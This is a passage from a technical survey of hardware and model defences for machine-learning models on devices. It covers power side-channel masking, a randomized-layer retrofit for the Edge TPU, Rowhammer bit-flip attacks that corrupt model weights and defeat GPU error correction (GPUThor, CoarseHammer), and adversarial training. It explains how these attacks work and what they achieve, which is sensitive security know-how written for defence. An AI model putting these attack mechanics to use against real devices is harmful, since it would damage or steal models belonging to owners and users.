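A device can score below 4.5 and still leak, because the score grows with the square root of the number of traces. If the averages are 10.2 and 10.0 and both variances are 4, the device passes with 1,000 traces in each set (a score of 2.2) but fails with 10,000 (a score of 7.1). A pass therefore means little unless the researchers report how many traces they collected.

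The test also compares only averages, so it can miss leakage that appears when an attacker combines measurements from several moments. A high score shows that the signal depends on the data in some way, but not that anyone can recover the weights.

### Splitting each number into random shares

The main hardware defence is *masking*. The chip splits each sensitive value into two or more random shares and computes on each share separately. No single share reveals the value.

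A neuron with inputs of 9 and 4 and weights of +1 and −1 should compute 9 − 4 = 5. A masked chip picks two random numbers, say 7 and 1, and splits the inputs into 7 + 2 and 1 + 3. It applies the weights to the random numbers, which gives 7 − 1 = 6, and then to the remainders, which gives 2 − 3 = −1. The two results add up to 5. At the next inference with the same inputs, the random numbers might be 3 and 8, and the partial results would be −5 and 10. An attacker who does not know the random numbers cannot predict either partial result, and so has no prediction to compare with the chip's power use.

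MaskedNet works on this principle. Additions are easy because the chip can process the shares independently. The next step, checking whether the total is positive, is harder because the chip must do it without adding the shares together. MaskedNet does this one bit at a time, using a chain of 19 small lookup tables with a fresh random bit for each.

Negative numbers caused a further problem. In most cryptography, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked value looks random. Ordinary neural networks keep the minus sign, which reveals information about the input. If the input and the random number both lie between 0 and 255, subtracting the random number gives a positive result about 75% of the time for inputs above 128, but only about 25% of the time for inputs below 128. MaskedNet calculates the sign with circuits designed to use nearly the same power whether the result is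 positive or negative. Dubey and colleagues could still tell the two signs apart after about 40,000 traces.

Later designs avoid this weakness. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) changes the network's arithmetic so that its numbers wrap around too. *BoMaNet*, which the MaskedNet researchers designed before *ModuloNET*, instead masks individual bits. It stores each secret bit as two random bits, which match if the secret is 0 and differ if it is 1.

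*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) also uses bit-level masking, and turns the whole network into a sequence of XOR and AND operations. XOR can work on each share separately, so it needs no extra protection. Masking takes so much circuitry because every AND needs a special circuit that combines the shares without exposing the secret. With these circuits, even the basic circuit for adding single bits takes five clock cycles.

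### What masking costs

The table gives the reported overheads of four masked designs. In an FPGA, lookup tables perform logic and flip-flops store bits. The last row comes from *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, which describes a dedicated chip rather than an FPGA.

| Design | Time or energy | Chip area | Compared with |
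|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 2.27 times as many clock cycles | 2.7 times as many lookup tables, 1.7 times as many flip-flops | The same network without masking |
| BoMaNet | 3.5% more latency | 5.9 times the area | The same network without masking |
| ModuloNET | Similar latency | 42.6% fewer lookup tables, 34.2% fewer flip-flops | Earlier protected designs |
| Threshold implementation chip | 5.5 times the energy | 64% more area | An unprotected accelerator |

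MaskedNet's abstract reports that the protected design has 2.8 times the latency and 2.3 times the area of the unprotected one. In the detailed results, latency rises from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, a factor of about 2.3, so the abstract may have swapped the two figures.

Designers can trade speed against circuit area. MaskedNet runs the two shares through the same adders one after the other, which roughly doubles the time. BoMaNet uses many more circuits and can finish one masked addition per clock cycle, so it loses almost no speed. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* finds that bit-level masking increases the product of area and delay by 4.7 to 5.4 times, depending on the type of adder. The dedicated chip needed much less extra area than BoMaNet, but a 5.5-fold increase in energy would be a serious problem in a battery-powered sensor.

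Most of these designs are FPGA prototypes. A company whose product already contains an FPGA with enough spare capacity could in principle load a masked design after sale. If the chip's circuits are fixed, the company can add this kind of masking only in the next generation. Some later designs pair masked circuits with a small programmable processor, so the same hardware can run new models with different network shapes.

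Masking can also run in software if the programmer controls the individual arithmetic operations, which many accelerators do not allow. In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022) designed masked operations for embedded devices. These operations make inference about 2 to 5 times slower.

### How masking fails

A *first-order* attack studies one intermediate value at a time, and two random shares should defeat it. MaskedNet resisted such an attack with 100,000 traces, and ModuloNET with up to a million. A *second-order* attack combines the leakage of both shares. It succeeded against MaskedNet with about 3,700 traces, whereas the unprotected version could be attacked with 200. The test board produced little noise, so Dubey and colleagues expect all these attacks to need more traces on a real product.

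Splitting values into three or more shares can resist second-order attacks, but each extra share adds overhead. Another option is to randomize the order of the calculations. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* reports that this impedes a simple second-order attack on its masked design.

A chip can also behave differently from its design. In *Bake It Till You Make It*, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) report that heat causes power leakage in masked neural networks. Makers usually cannot fix such a leak in chips they have already sold, so they need to test these designs thoroughly before manufacture.

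### Changing the model instead of the chip

The Edge TPU is a Google accelerator for small devices. Its circuits are fixed, and developers have to convert their models with Google's compiler, which accepts only 8-bit weights and a limited set of operations. The chip has no conditional instructions. These limits rule out the masking methods described above and defences that skip or reorder individual calculations.

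Kurian and colleagues therefore put the defence in the model file. They train several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights, and the device chooses among them at random. Their attacker has physical access, knows the model's architecture and can choose its inputs, but does not know the weights. Training works as follows:

1. The developer creates *V* versions of each layer, each with its own starting weights.
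2. For each small batch of training examples, the training program picks one version of every layer at random and makes predictions with that combination.
3. It calculates a *loss*, a number that training tries to reduce. The loss combines the errors in the predictions with a penalty for similarity between versions of the same layer. The developer sets the strength of the penalty with a number called λ.
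4. The program adjusts only the versions it has just used. Over many batches, each version learns to work with any version of the layers before and after it.

The published algorithm subtracts the similarity term, which would make the versions more alike. The appendix describes the term as a penalty, so a developer implementing the method should add it instead.

During inference, the model has to choose a version without an "if" instruction, so it multiplies each version by 0 or 1 and adds the results. For example, with three versions, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and the selection (0, 1, 0), the chip calculates 0 × *X* + 1 × *Y* + 0 × *Z*, which leaves only *Y*. This works for simple layers, but the compiler requires fixed weights in convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns. For those, the chip runs every version in random order and uses the same multiplication to keep only one result.

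A model with *L* layers and *V* versions of each layer has *V* to the power of *L* possible combinations, so four layers with three versions each give 81. This number overstates the protection, because an attacker who studies one layer at a time faces only that layer's three versions.

### Why separation matters more than the number of versions

Switching between versions makes the signal vary more from one inference to the next. In the t-score, the difference between the averages stays about the same while the variances below the line grow, so the score falls. Kurian and colleagues derive a formula that estimates the new score from two measurements:

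*t*(*V*, *d*) ≤ *t*₁ / √( ((*V* − 1)/*V*) × (*A*/*B*) × *d*² + 1 )

*A*/*B* = (2/*d*₀²) × ((*t*₁/*t*₂)² − 1)

The distance *d* is the Euclidean distance between the weights of the two closest versions of a layer. *t*₁ is the score of the unprotected model, and *t*₂ is the score with two versions separated by *d*₀. The ratio *A*/*B* compares the variation from switching versions with the variation already present from inputs and noise.

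In a small digit-recognition model, the second layer's score fell from 312 without protection to 101 with two versions, which makes *A*/*B* about 17.1/*d*₀². Using eight versions at the same separation would give a score of 312/√(7/8 × 17.1 + 1), or about 78. Doubling the separation between two versions would give 312/√(1/2 × 17.1 × 4 + 1), or about 53.

The number of versions enters the formula only through (*V* − 1)/*V*, which is 1/2 for two versions and never exceeds 1, so even an unlimited number at the original separation would lower the score only to about 73. The formula squares the separation and sets no such ceiling on it. Increasing the separation also adds no computation to each inference, whereas every extra version takes up storage and usually computation. Adding versions can also bring them closer together. When Kurian and colleagues went from two versions to eight, the smallest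 separation in the second layer shrank, which cancelled part of the benefit.

Developers should treat the formula as an estimate, although its designers call it an upper bound. It assumes that the signal varies in proportion to the distance between versions. But two versions can be far apart and still produce nearly the same signal for a particular input, and the true score would then be higher than the formula predicts. The derivation also assumes that the versions differ only slightly, while the defence works best when they differ a lot. In tests with three to eight versions, the predictions for the second layer differed from the measured scores by 12 on average. That is accurate enough to compare designs, but too rough to show whether one will pass a threshold of 4.5.

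### What the Edge TPU tests found

Kurian and colleagues measured electromagnetic signals from a Google Coral board with an Edge TPU. They tested three models: the small digit model, one that classifies small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and a larger image classifier called EfficientNet-EdgeTPU-S. In EfficientNet, they protected only the first two layers, which earlier researchers had attacked successfully.

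| Model | Versions per protected layer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Inference time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 | +0.6 | 3.43 times | 2.29 times |
| Digits | 4 | −1.3 | 3.65 times | 2.60 times |
| Digits | 6 | −0.57 | 5.57 times | 4.23 times |
| Digits | 8 | −0.5 | 5.14 times | 4.33 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.58 times | 2.06 times |
| EfficientNet | 3, in two layers | −0.3 | 3.17 times | 1.04 times |

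The loss of accuracy never exceeded 1.3 percentage points, and it did not grow steadily with the number of versions. The delay is a bigger problem. EfficientNet's processing time rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds per image, which reduced its speed from about 51 images a second to 16. That rate may be enough for a camera at a gate, but probably not for a car that has to detect pedestrians. The model file grew by only 4% because most of the weights are in layers the researchers did not change.

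Running two layers three times can at most triple the total time, so some of EfficientNet's delay must come from the selection step or from moving data. Kurian and colleagues expect a lower overhead on chips that can choose a version directly. Each training pass through the data took 2.7 times as long for EfficientNet and up to 30 times as long for the digit model with eight versions, but the developer trains each model only once.

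Leakage fell in the later layers. In the CIFAR-10 model, the scores of the second to fourth convolutional layers fell by 44 to 60%, and the highest score in the final layers fell from 272 to 20. Leakage also fell by 54 to 77% in EfficientNet's unprotected later layers, because the random choices earlier in the model changed their inputs. All of these scores still remained well above 4.5.

The defence had less effect on the first layer, whose score fell only from 155 to 152 in the digit model and by 10% in the CIFAR-10 model. Kurian and colleagues attribute this to the input. The test compares a fixed input with random ones, and the first layer processes the input directly, so the signals differ whichever weights the chip uses. A high score there may therefore reflect the input more than the weights. These differences also mean that the defence does little to hide private inputs, such as a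 patient's scan. EfficientNet was an exception. Its first-layer score fell by 71%, from 511 to 146. It had three versions rather than two, but by the formula that should make only a small difference.

To get closer to the threshold, the researchers trained the digit model with eight versions and raised λ from 0.3 to 12,500. Most of the second layer's scores then fell below 4.5, with a peak slightly above it, while the first layer peaked at 42. However, this test used 20,000 traces, and the earlier one that gave 312 and 101 used 100,000. Five times as many traces would multiply the scores by about 2.2, so a score of 4.5 would become about 10, which is still far below 101 but would no longer pass. Kurian and colleagues claim that a high-diversity configuration changes accuracy by less than 1%, but their table of accuracy and delay omits that configuration.

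### What the retrofit gains and gives up

The retrofit's advantage over masked accelerators is that it works on chips people already own, such as the Edge TPU. A model developer can apply it without the chip maker's help, provided there is a way to deliver the new model file.

In exchange, the developer accepts a weaker kind of protection. Masking aims to remove the link between the secret and the average signal, so a first-order attacker should learn nothing however many traces they collect. The retrofit leaves that link in place and adds more variation, which an attacker can average out. Because the score grows with the square root of the number of traces, a drop from 312 to 101 means the attacker needs about 9.5 times as many traces to get the same score. This would slow an attacker who owns the device but not stop them, because the protected digit model takes 7.53 milliseconds per inference,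 and a million inferences would take about two hours.

The high-diversity version would require an attacker to collect many more traces, and may make some attacks impractical. The evidence so far consists of leakage scores. Kurian and colleagues did not try to recover the weights from a protected model, which an attacker might attempt by, for example, sorting the traces by version and studying each group separately. The MaskedNet researchers did attack their own design, and found its second-order weakness.

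The retrofit also depends on other software being secure. The protected model receives its random selection as an extra input, so someone who controls the operating system could presumably supply the same selection every time. They could also copy the model file if nothing else protects it. Hiding the weights from an electromagnetic probe is therefore useful only if easier ways of reading them are already blocked.

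The retrofit also cannot protect a model that has already shipped without it, since an attacker can keep one device offline and continue measuring the old version. Developers therefore benefit most from this defence if they include it when they first release a valuable model, even on old hardware.

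## Keeping stored weights from being corrupted

An attacker who cannot read a model's weights may still be able to change them. Altering a few bits can make a recognition model no more accurate than random guessing, and the device's owner may see no sign except wrong answers. Unlike copying the weights, changing them requires access to the memory of the victim's own device, usually through another program running there. A camera that runs only its maker's software has few such openings, while there are more on a phone with many apps, or on a workstation or server whose users share a graphics card.

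### Why a single flip can ruin a model

Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, a format called FP16. One bit holds the sign, five bits hold an exponent *e* and ten bits hold a fraction *f*. For ordinary values, the weight is

*w* = ± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1,024)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary, and a fraction of 0. If the first exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight becomes about 0.5005. Every weight smaller than 2 has a 0 as its first exponent bit, and most trained weights are far smaller than 2. Flipping that bit tends to turn a small weight into a very large one, which distorts the calculations in every later layer.

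Quantized weights are less fragile. With the scale of 0.01 used earlier, 0.42 becomes 42, or 00101010. Flipping the first bit subtracts 128, which gives −86 and a weight of −0.86. No single flip can move this weight by more than 1.28. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier researchers therefore regarded quantization as a protection against random flips. The paper's own attack, CoarseHammer, exploits the numbers that are left unquantized.

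### How Rowhammer works

The main memory of most devices is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and their charge slowly leaks away, so the device has to refresh every row many times a second. To read a bit, the memory chip activates the whole row that contains it, which slightly speeds up the leakage in nearby rows. A Rowhammer attack activates one row thousands of times between refreshes, until a weak cell nearby loses enough charge to change its value.

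*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that flipping a bit on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, took at least 12,300 activations within one refresh period. It cites earlier tests in which this threshold fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in the newer DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type used in phones, so newer memory is not necessarily safer.

Weak cells are rare, and their positions differ from chip to chip. An attacker has to find some and then get the victim's data placed on them. Researchers have done both with ordinary user permissions.

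### Refreshing the rows at risk

*Targeted row refresh* is a hardware defence inside the memory chip. The chip tracks rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early, before the cells lose too much charge. Most DDR4 modules include it, and it works without support from the operating system or the model.

This defence is limited because the chip can track only a few rows at once. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the A6000's memory tracks up to 16 rows in each *bank*, a section of a memory chip. An attack that also activates enough decoy rows can make the chip stop tracking the real target. The DDR5 standard now includes an activation counter for every row, which removes this limit, but device makers can get these counters only by buying memory that has them.

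### Error-correcting memory, step by step

ECC memory does not prevent flips, but repairs the data when a program reads it. A small example with four data bits and four check bits shows how. Seven of the eight bits have the positions 1 to 7. Three check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data bits occupy the other four. The memory sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s:

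- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The eighth bit makes the number of 1s in the whole set even. When a program reads the data, the hardware counts the 1s again. If one bit has flipped, the numbers assigned to the failing checks add up to that bit's position.

| Flipped positions | Failing checks | 1s in the whole set | What the hardware does |
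|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4, which add up to 5 | Odd | Flips position 5 back, which restores the data |
| 3 and 5 | 2 and 4, which add up to 6 | Even | Reports an error that it cannot correct |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7 | Odd | Flips position 7, which was correct, so four bits are now wrong |

Three flips produce the same pattern of failures as a single flip at position 7, so the hardware reports a successful correction and the program continues with wrong data.

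Real memory uses larger blocks, because the number of check bits grows much more slowly than the amount of data. Nvidia does not publish its error-correcting code, but in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from their experiments that the A6000 stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. This adds 6.25% to the data stored, or 3 GB on a 48 GB card. Correcting every single-bit flip and detecting every double-bit flip in 16 bytes requires at least nine check bits. If the A6000 uses only eight, a few double-bit flips must go undetected.

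An uncorrectable error on one of these cards stops every program using the card, which then needs a reset. So the model rarely runs with corrupted weights, but it also stops working.

### How ECC fared on graphics cards

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar produced the first known Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card in 2025. They found only eight flips in the four memory banks they tested, but a single flip in the first exponent bit of an FP16 weight cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%. Four other classifiers also fell to about 0.1%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories.

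These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, with the flip landing on a different weight each time. The 50 attempts took about half an hour per model, and on average eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect. The attack also did little damage to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the available flips fell on the first exponent bit. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, and ECC was off.

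The Hacker News (2025) reported that Nvidia advised customers in July 2025 to turn on ECC. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10%. Some cloud providers do not let their customers turn it on. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC built into the memory chips turn it on automatically.

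Three more attacks followed in April 2026. They corrupted the graphics card's *page tables*, the records of which memory each program may use, and then took control of the whole computer. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the first two required the computer's IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, to be off. The third worked with the IOMMU on. ECC still stopped all three, because they produced too few flips for two to fall in the same 16-byte block.

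GPUThor changed this by activating the rows next to its target many more times while still getting past targeted row refresh. The table shows Lin and colleagues' figures for the A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per GB |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 |

Across four workstation cards, GPUThor caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per GB. The increase matters because double flips, where two flips land in the same block, grow with the square of the number of flips. If *n* flips fall at random among *B* blocks, about *n*²/2*B* pairs will share a block. GPUThor found 57,247 flips in half a gigabyte of the A6000's memory, or about 33.6 million blocks. The formula predicts 49 pairs, and the researchers found 53. At GDDRHammer's flip rate, it predicts 0.002 pairs in the same amount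 of memory.

With ECC still off, Lin and colleagues counted 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three across all four cards. They then turned ECC on and attacked the A6000 again, for about a day on each of four banks. This caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error, in which the hardware miscorrected a triple flip by changing a fourth bit. The card crashed about once an hour. If each recovery took about 20 minutes, as in one study of cloud systems, the card would be out of use for nearly a quarter of the time. The card also retires a damaged row after each uncorrectable error, but it has only eight spare rows per bank. It used them up within 18 hours and then reported itself as faulty.

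The researchers also gained full control of the host computer with ECC on. After about four days of preparation, the final stage took less than two minutes. They succeeded even with the IOMMU on when they used the silent error. They could also use an uncorrectable error, because programs on the card keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the hardware detects one, but this worked only with the IOMMU off. The researchers tested ECC only on the A6000, because a cloud provider controlled the setting on the other three cards, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports the takeover with ECC on for all four.

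Lin and colleagues did not test whether GPUThor can reduce a model's accuracy with ECC on. Such an attack would probably be slow, since there was only one silent error in four days, and an error would also have to hit an important bit of an important weight. The takeover is a more serious threat to a deployed model, because it lets the attacker copy or replace an unprotected model without flipping any more bits.

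The evidence that these attacks work comes from only one generation of cards. GPUThor caused no flips on the newer workstation cards tested, or on a server card with HBM2, a different type of memory. The paper argues that a triple flip would also defeat the ECC on Nvidia's A100 server cards, but GPUHammer found no flips on an A100. The cards that showed no flips may have stronger defences, or may need a different attack.

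Nvidia issued security notice 5873 in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research, summarised it for the organisations that run its machines. Nvidia still recommends ECC, but now together with a properly configured IOMMU, monitoring for memory errors and a review of who shares each card. It also recommends data-centre products for customers who need more assurance. OSG warns that neither ECC nor a driver update is a complete defence by itself. The Next Web reports that the researchers plan to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026.

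### Checking the weights in software

A developer can also add checks to the model or to the program that runs it. The kind that uses the fewest resources is a *checksum*, a short number calculated from a group of weights. The program stores the correct checksum, periodically recalculates it and raises an alarm if the result differs.

A program can add up 512 eight-bit weights and store two binary digits of the total, those worth 128 and 256, as a checksum. Flipping a weight's highest bit changes the total by 128, which always changes the digit worth 128. The checksum adds two bits to the weights' 4,096, or about 0.05%, while an error-correcting code (ECC) adds 128 times as much.

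This checksum misses some changes. If one flip raises a weight by 128 and another lowers a different weight by 128, the total stays the same. A flip in the last bit of a weight changes the total by only 1, which usually leaves both stored digits unchanged. A checksum also cannot repair the weights, since it does not record which one changed. The program has to load a clean copy of the model from storage, and an attacker who is still on the device can then try again.

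Some defences concentrate protection where researchers expect an attack. RADAR, which puts checksums on groups of weights, focuses on the first bits of 8-bit weights because earlier attacks almost always chose them. Many attackers search for the weights whose alteration would do the most damage, so NeuroPots creates decoys by making a few weights look like ideal targets, and protects those with checksums. Other designs move the weights in memory so that an attacker's list of locations goes out of date.

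Two further defences monitor the model's behaviour instead of its weights. Ranger limits the output of each activation layer to the range seen on training data, which stops a huge value caused by a corrupted weight from spreading through the rest of the model. DeepDyve runs a smaller checking model beside the main one. If their outputs differ, the main model repeats its calculation, which helps when a brief processor fault caused the error.

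### The small numbers that most checks leave out

CoarseHammer gets around most of these defences by attacking different numbers. In a quantized model, most weights have 8 bits or fewer, but developers keep a few small arrays at higher precision because errors in them would do too much harm. In the convolutional networks used for images and sound, these arrays hold the *biases*, which a layer adds to its results. In language models, they mostly hold *normalization weights*, which rescale the signals between layers.

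A bias typically has 32 bits, and its scale is the scale of the weights multiplied by the scale of the layer's inputs. If these are 0.01 and 0.02, each step of the bias equals 0.0002. Flipping the bit that represents 2^30 steps changes the bias by about 215,000, compared with at most 1.28 for an 8-bit weight in the same layer. The layer adds the bias to every result in one *channel*, the set of outputs that respond to a particular pattern. The whole channel then sticks at its highest or lowest permitted value, regardless of the camera image.

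Abumandour and colleagues tested six convolutional networks and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They first spread up to 64 random bit flips over all the parameters, which hardly changed the typical accuracy of five of the six networks. They then restricted the flips to the high-precision arrays and assumed that every chosen bit would flip. For every model, at least 81.5% of the runs reduced accuracy to no better than that of always giving the most common answer. A typical run that did so needed at most 24 flips.

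In an experiment on a desktop computer whose memory had targeted row refresh, the attack typically lowered all four language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, from between 56.5 and 63.3% to 25%. The accuracy of a version of ResNet50 that sorts images into ten categories fell from 96.1 to 21.6%.

The attacker in these tests ran an ordinary program on the victim's computer and knew the model's architecture, but not its weights. Obfuscating the weights would therefore not have helped, although hiding the architecture might have. Storing the main weights with only 4 bits did not help either, because the biases and normalization weights were still stored as before. Further training during the attack let two of the six networks recover some accuracy between flips, but both finished far less accurate than they started.

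Abumandour and colleagues also tested Ranger and DeepDyve. Ranger did not change the attack's success rate on any of the six convolutional networks. Quantized models already limit each layer's output to what fits in 8 bits, and Ranger's limits were the same in 91% of the layers. A stuck channel's output stays within these limits, so Ranger leaves it unchanged. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the attack's success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs on the other five networks.

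DeepDyve detected the attack. Its checking model, half the size of the main one, normally gave a different answer from the main model on 9% of inputs. After 20 bit flips in each model, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs. It could not restore the right answers because it repeated the calculation with the same corrupted weights. The jump from 9% to more than 96% would still be an obvious signal to reload both models, but the researchers did not test this.

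They did not test RADAR or NeuroPots against CoarseHammer. They argue that these defences guard the main weights, or decoys among them, so flips in the biases would go unnoticed. This follows from how the defences work, but a developer could fix it by extending the checksums to the biases.

### What an owner or developer can repair

Software can only reduce the risk on the graphics cards, because the weak cells, the row tracker and the ECC circuits are fixed in hardware. An administrator can turn on the IOMMU and stop untrusted users from sharing a card. A driver that stopped programs sooner after an uncorrectable error might also prevent the takeover that relies on the 10-millisecond delay, but it would not stop one that uses a silent error.

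Monitoring helps too, because an attack usually causes many corrected errors before a successful triple flip. Lin and colleagues warn that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an administrator has to react early. A stronger code that survives several flips in one block would need new hardware and use more memory and bandwidth. An owner who must let untrusted programs run on one of these four card models can remove the weakness only by replacing the card.

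The arrays that CoarseHammer attacks are so small that a program could keep three copies of each and use the value that at least two copies agree on. An attacker would then have to flip the same bit in two copies. In the four language models, these arrays hold less than 0.04% of the parameter data, so two extra copies would add less than 0.08%. The largest proportional increase would be about 19%, in a speech model with 22,600 parameters, but that is only 5 KB. Nobody appears to have tested this defence against CoarseHammer, and the program would have to compare the copies often enough to catch a flip before it affected many answers.

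The developer could deliver such a change in an ordinary app or model update. The operating system's maker could also help. CoarseHammer gets the victim's data onto weak cells by exploiting the predictable order in which Linux reuses freed memory. Abumandour and colleagues suggest making this order random, which would need no new hardware but would slow the system somewhat. Another software design, Citadel, keeps different programs' memory physically apart so that one program cannot disturb another's rows. It uses 7.2% more memory on average, slightly more than ECC does on the A6000.

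Hardware protection still covers more than software protection. ECC protects every byte equally, so it would correct an isolated bit flip in a bias as well as one in an ordinary weight. It also protects the program's code, which some attacks corrupt instead of the model and which checksums on weights don't cover. Some accelerators keep biases in memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer cannot reach them. For a device without ECC or such an accelerator, protecting the small arrays in software is probably the most useful defence a model developer can add after the device is sold.

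## Resisting inputs crafted to mislead the model

An attacker who controls only the input can use an adversarial example to make a model give the wrong answer, because the weakness lies in what the model learned during training. Secret weights, error-free memory and correctly signed software do not remove this weakness.

Most of the protections described so far do little against inputs crafted to mislead the model. Huang and colleagues sort the defences for phones into obfuscation, authorization, TEEs and watermarking. None of these makes the model respond correctly to a misleading input, although hiding the weights makes it harder for an attacker to find one.

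### How small changes add up

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer. The border between two regions is a *decision boundary*, and an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cross it.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight with a typical size of 0.01 and adds up the results. Changing one number by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the total by only 0.0003. Changing all 3,072 by the same amount, each in the most harmful direction, moves the total by about 0.92, yet a person might not notice any difference in the image.

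An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate which way to change each pixel to increase the loss, using the *gradient*, which shows how the loss changes as the input changes. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by trying many inputs on the model, or calculate it on a surrogate model and hope that the altered input also misleads the real one.

### Training the model on attacks

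*Adversarial training* makes the model practise on such inputs. Researchers usually write it as a problem with a minimum and a maximum:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], with no part of *δ* larger than *ε*

Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct answer, *θ* is the model's weights and *L* is the loss. The change to the image is *δ*, and *ε* limits its size. The maximum represents an attacker's search for the permitted change that makes the current model most wrong. The minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The new weights have different weak points, so the program must repeat the search for every batch.

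The true maximum is too difficult to find for a large network, so *projected gradient descent* (PGD) is usually used instead. It takes several small steps in the harmful direction and trims the change back to the limit after each one. The model therefore learns to resist changes that this search can find within *ε*, but it may not resist larger ones.

Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten search steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The developer does this work before release, usually in a data centre. It adds no layers or weights to the network, so inference on the device takes no longer unless the developer chooses a bigger network to recover lost accuracy.

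*David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) tested this defence on three models for Arm Cortex-M microcontrollers. One sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten categories, another detected whether a person was in a picture, and the third recognised diseases of coffee plants. The study covered ten attacks and six defences, with the models' numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Costa and Pinto could not calculate exact gradients for the quantized models, so they trained each model at full precision and quantized it afterwards. Defences that worked at full precision still worked after quantization.

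The table shows the accuracy of the 8-bit models with and without adversarial training. For both attacks, Costa and Pinto used the 32-bit versions to create the misleading images, then tested the 8-bit versions on them.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | Person detection | Coffee diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, no defence | 87.5% | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| Ordinary images, adversarial training | 81.8% | 78.5% | 96.0% |
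| AutoAttack, no defence | 9.8% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| AutoAttack, adversarial training | 73.2% | 81.4% | 76.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, no defence | 5.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner, adversarial training | 18.0% | 42.6% | 29.5% |

The trained person detector seems to do better under AutoAttack than on ordinary images, presumably because the attack used only a sample of the images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

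AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, keeps its changes within a fixed limit, while Carlini–Wagner has no such limit and looks for the smallest change that works. Adversarial training increased the distance between the images and the decision boundary, so most attacks within the limit failed, but many larger changes still worked. For the person detector, the average distance rose from 0.22 to 2.80 by one measure. People notice larger changes more easily, but this helps little at an unguarded gate.

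Other kinds of training gave less consistent protection. *Defensive distillation* trains a second model on the first one's confidence scores. On CIFAR-10, the resulting 8-bit model kept 65.7% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 5.0% under Carlini–Wagner. *Ensemble adversarial training*, which uses misleading images made with other models, gave 8.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly worse than no defence. A developer therefore needs results from several attacks before relying on any of these methods.

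### Why quantized models seemed safer

In the 2024 tests, quantization alone appeared to protect the model. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy without any other defence. "Direct" attacks searched for misleading images using the version being tested, and "transferred" attacks used the 32-bit version.

| Attack | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, direct | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
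| Square, transferred | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| DeepFool, transferred | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack, transferred | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Boundary, direct | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

Rounding explains part of the pattern. If a model rounds colour values in steps of 16, everything from 96 to 111 counts as the same value. A change from 100 to 105 disappears, but a change from 110 to 113 becomes a change of 16. Costa and Pinto found that quantization weakens small changes and can amplify larger ones. Quantization also moved images further from the decision boundary. The Boundary attack still succeeded on the 8-bit model, but it had to change each image about seven times as much as on the 32-bit model.

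The Square attack's results have another cause. The attack tries square-shaped changes at random and keeps those that make the model more wrong. On a quantized model, many small changes have no effect on the output, so the search has little to guide it. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. The drop from 82.3% to 29.9% with transferred images shows that misleading images exist but the attack fails to find them.

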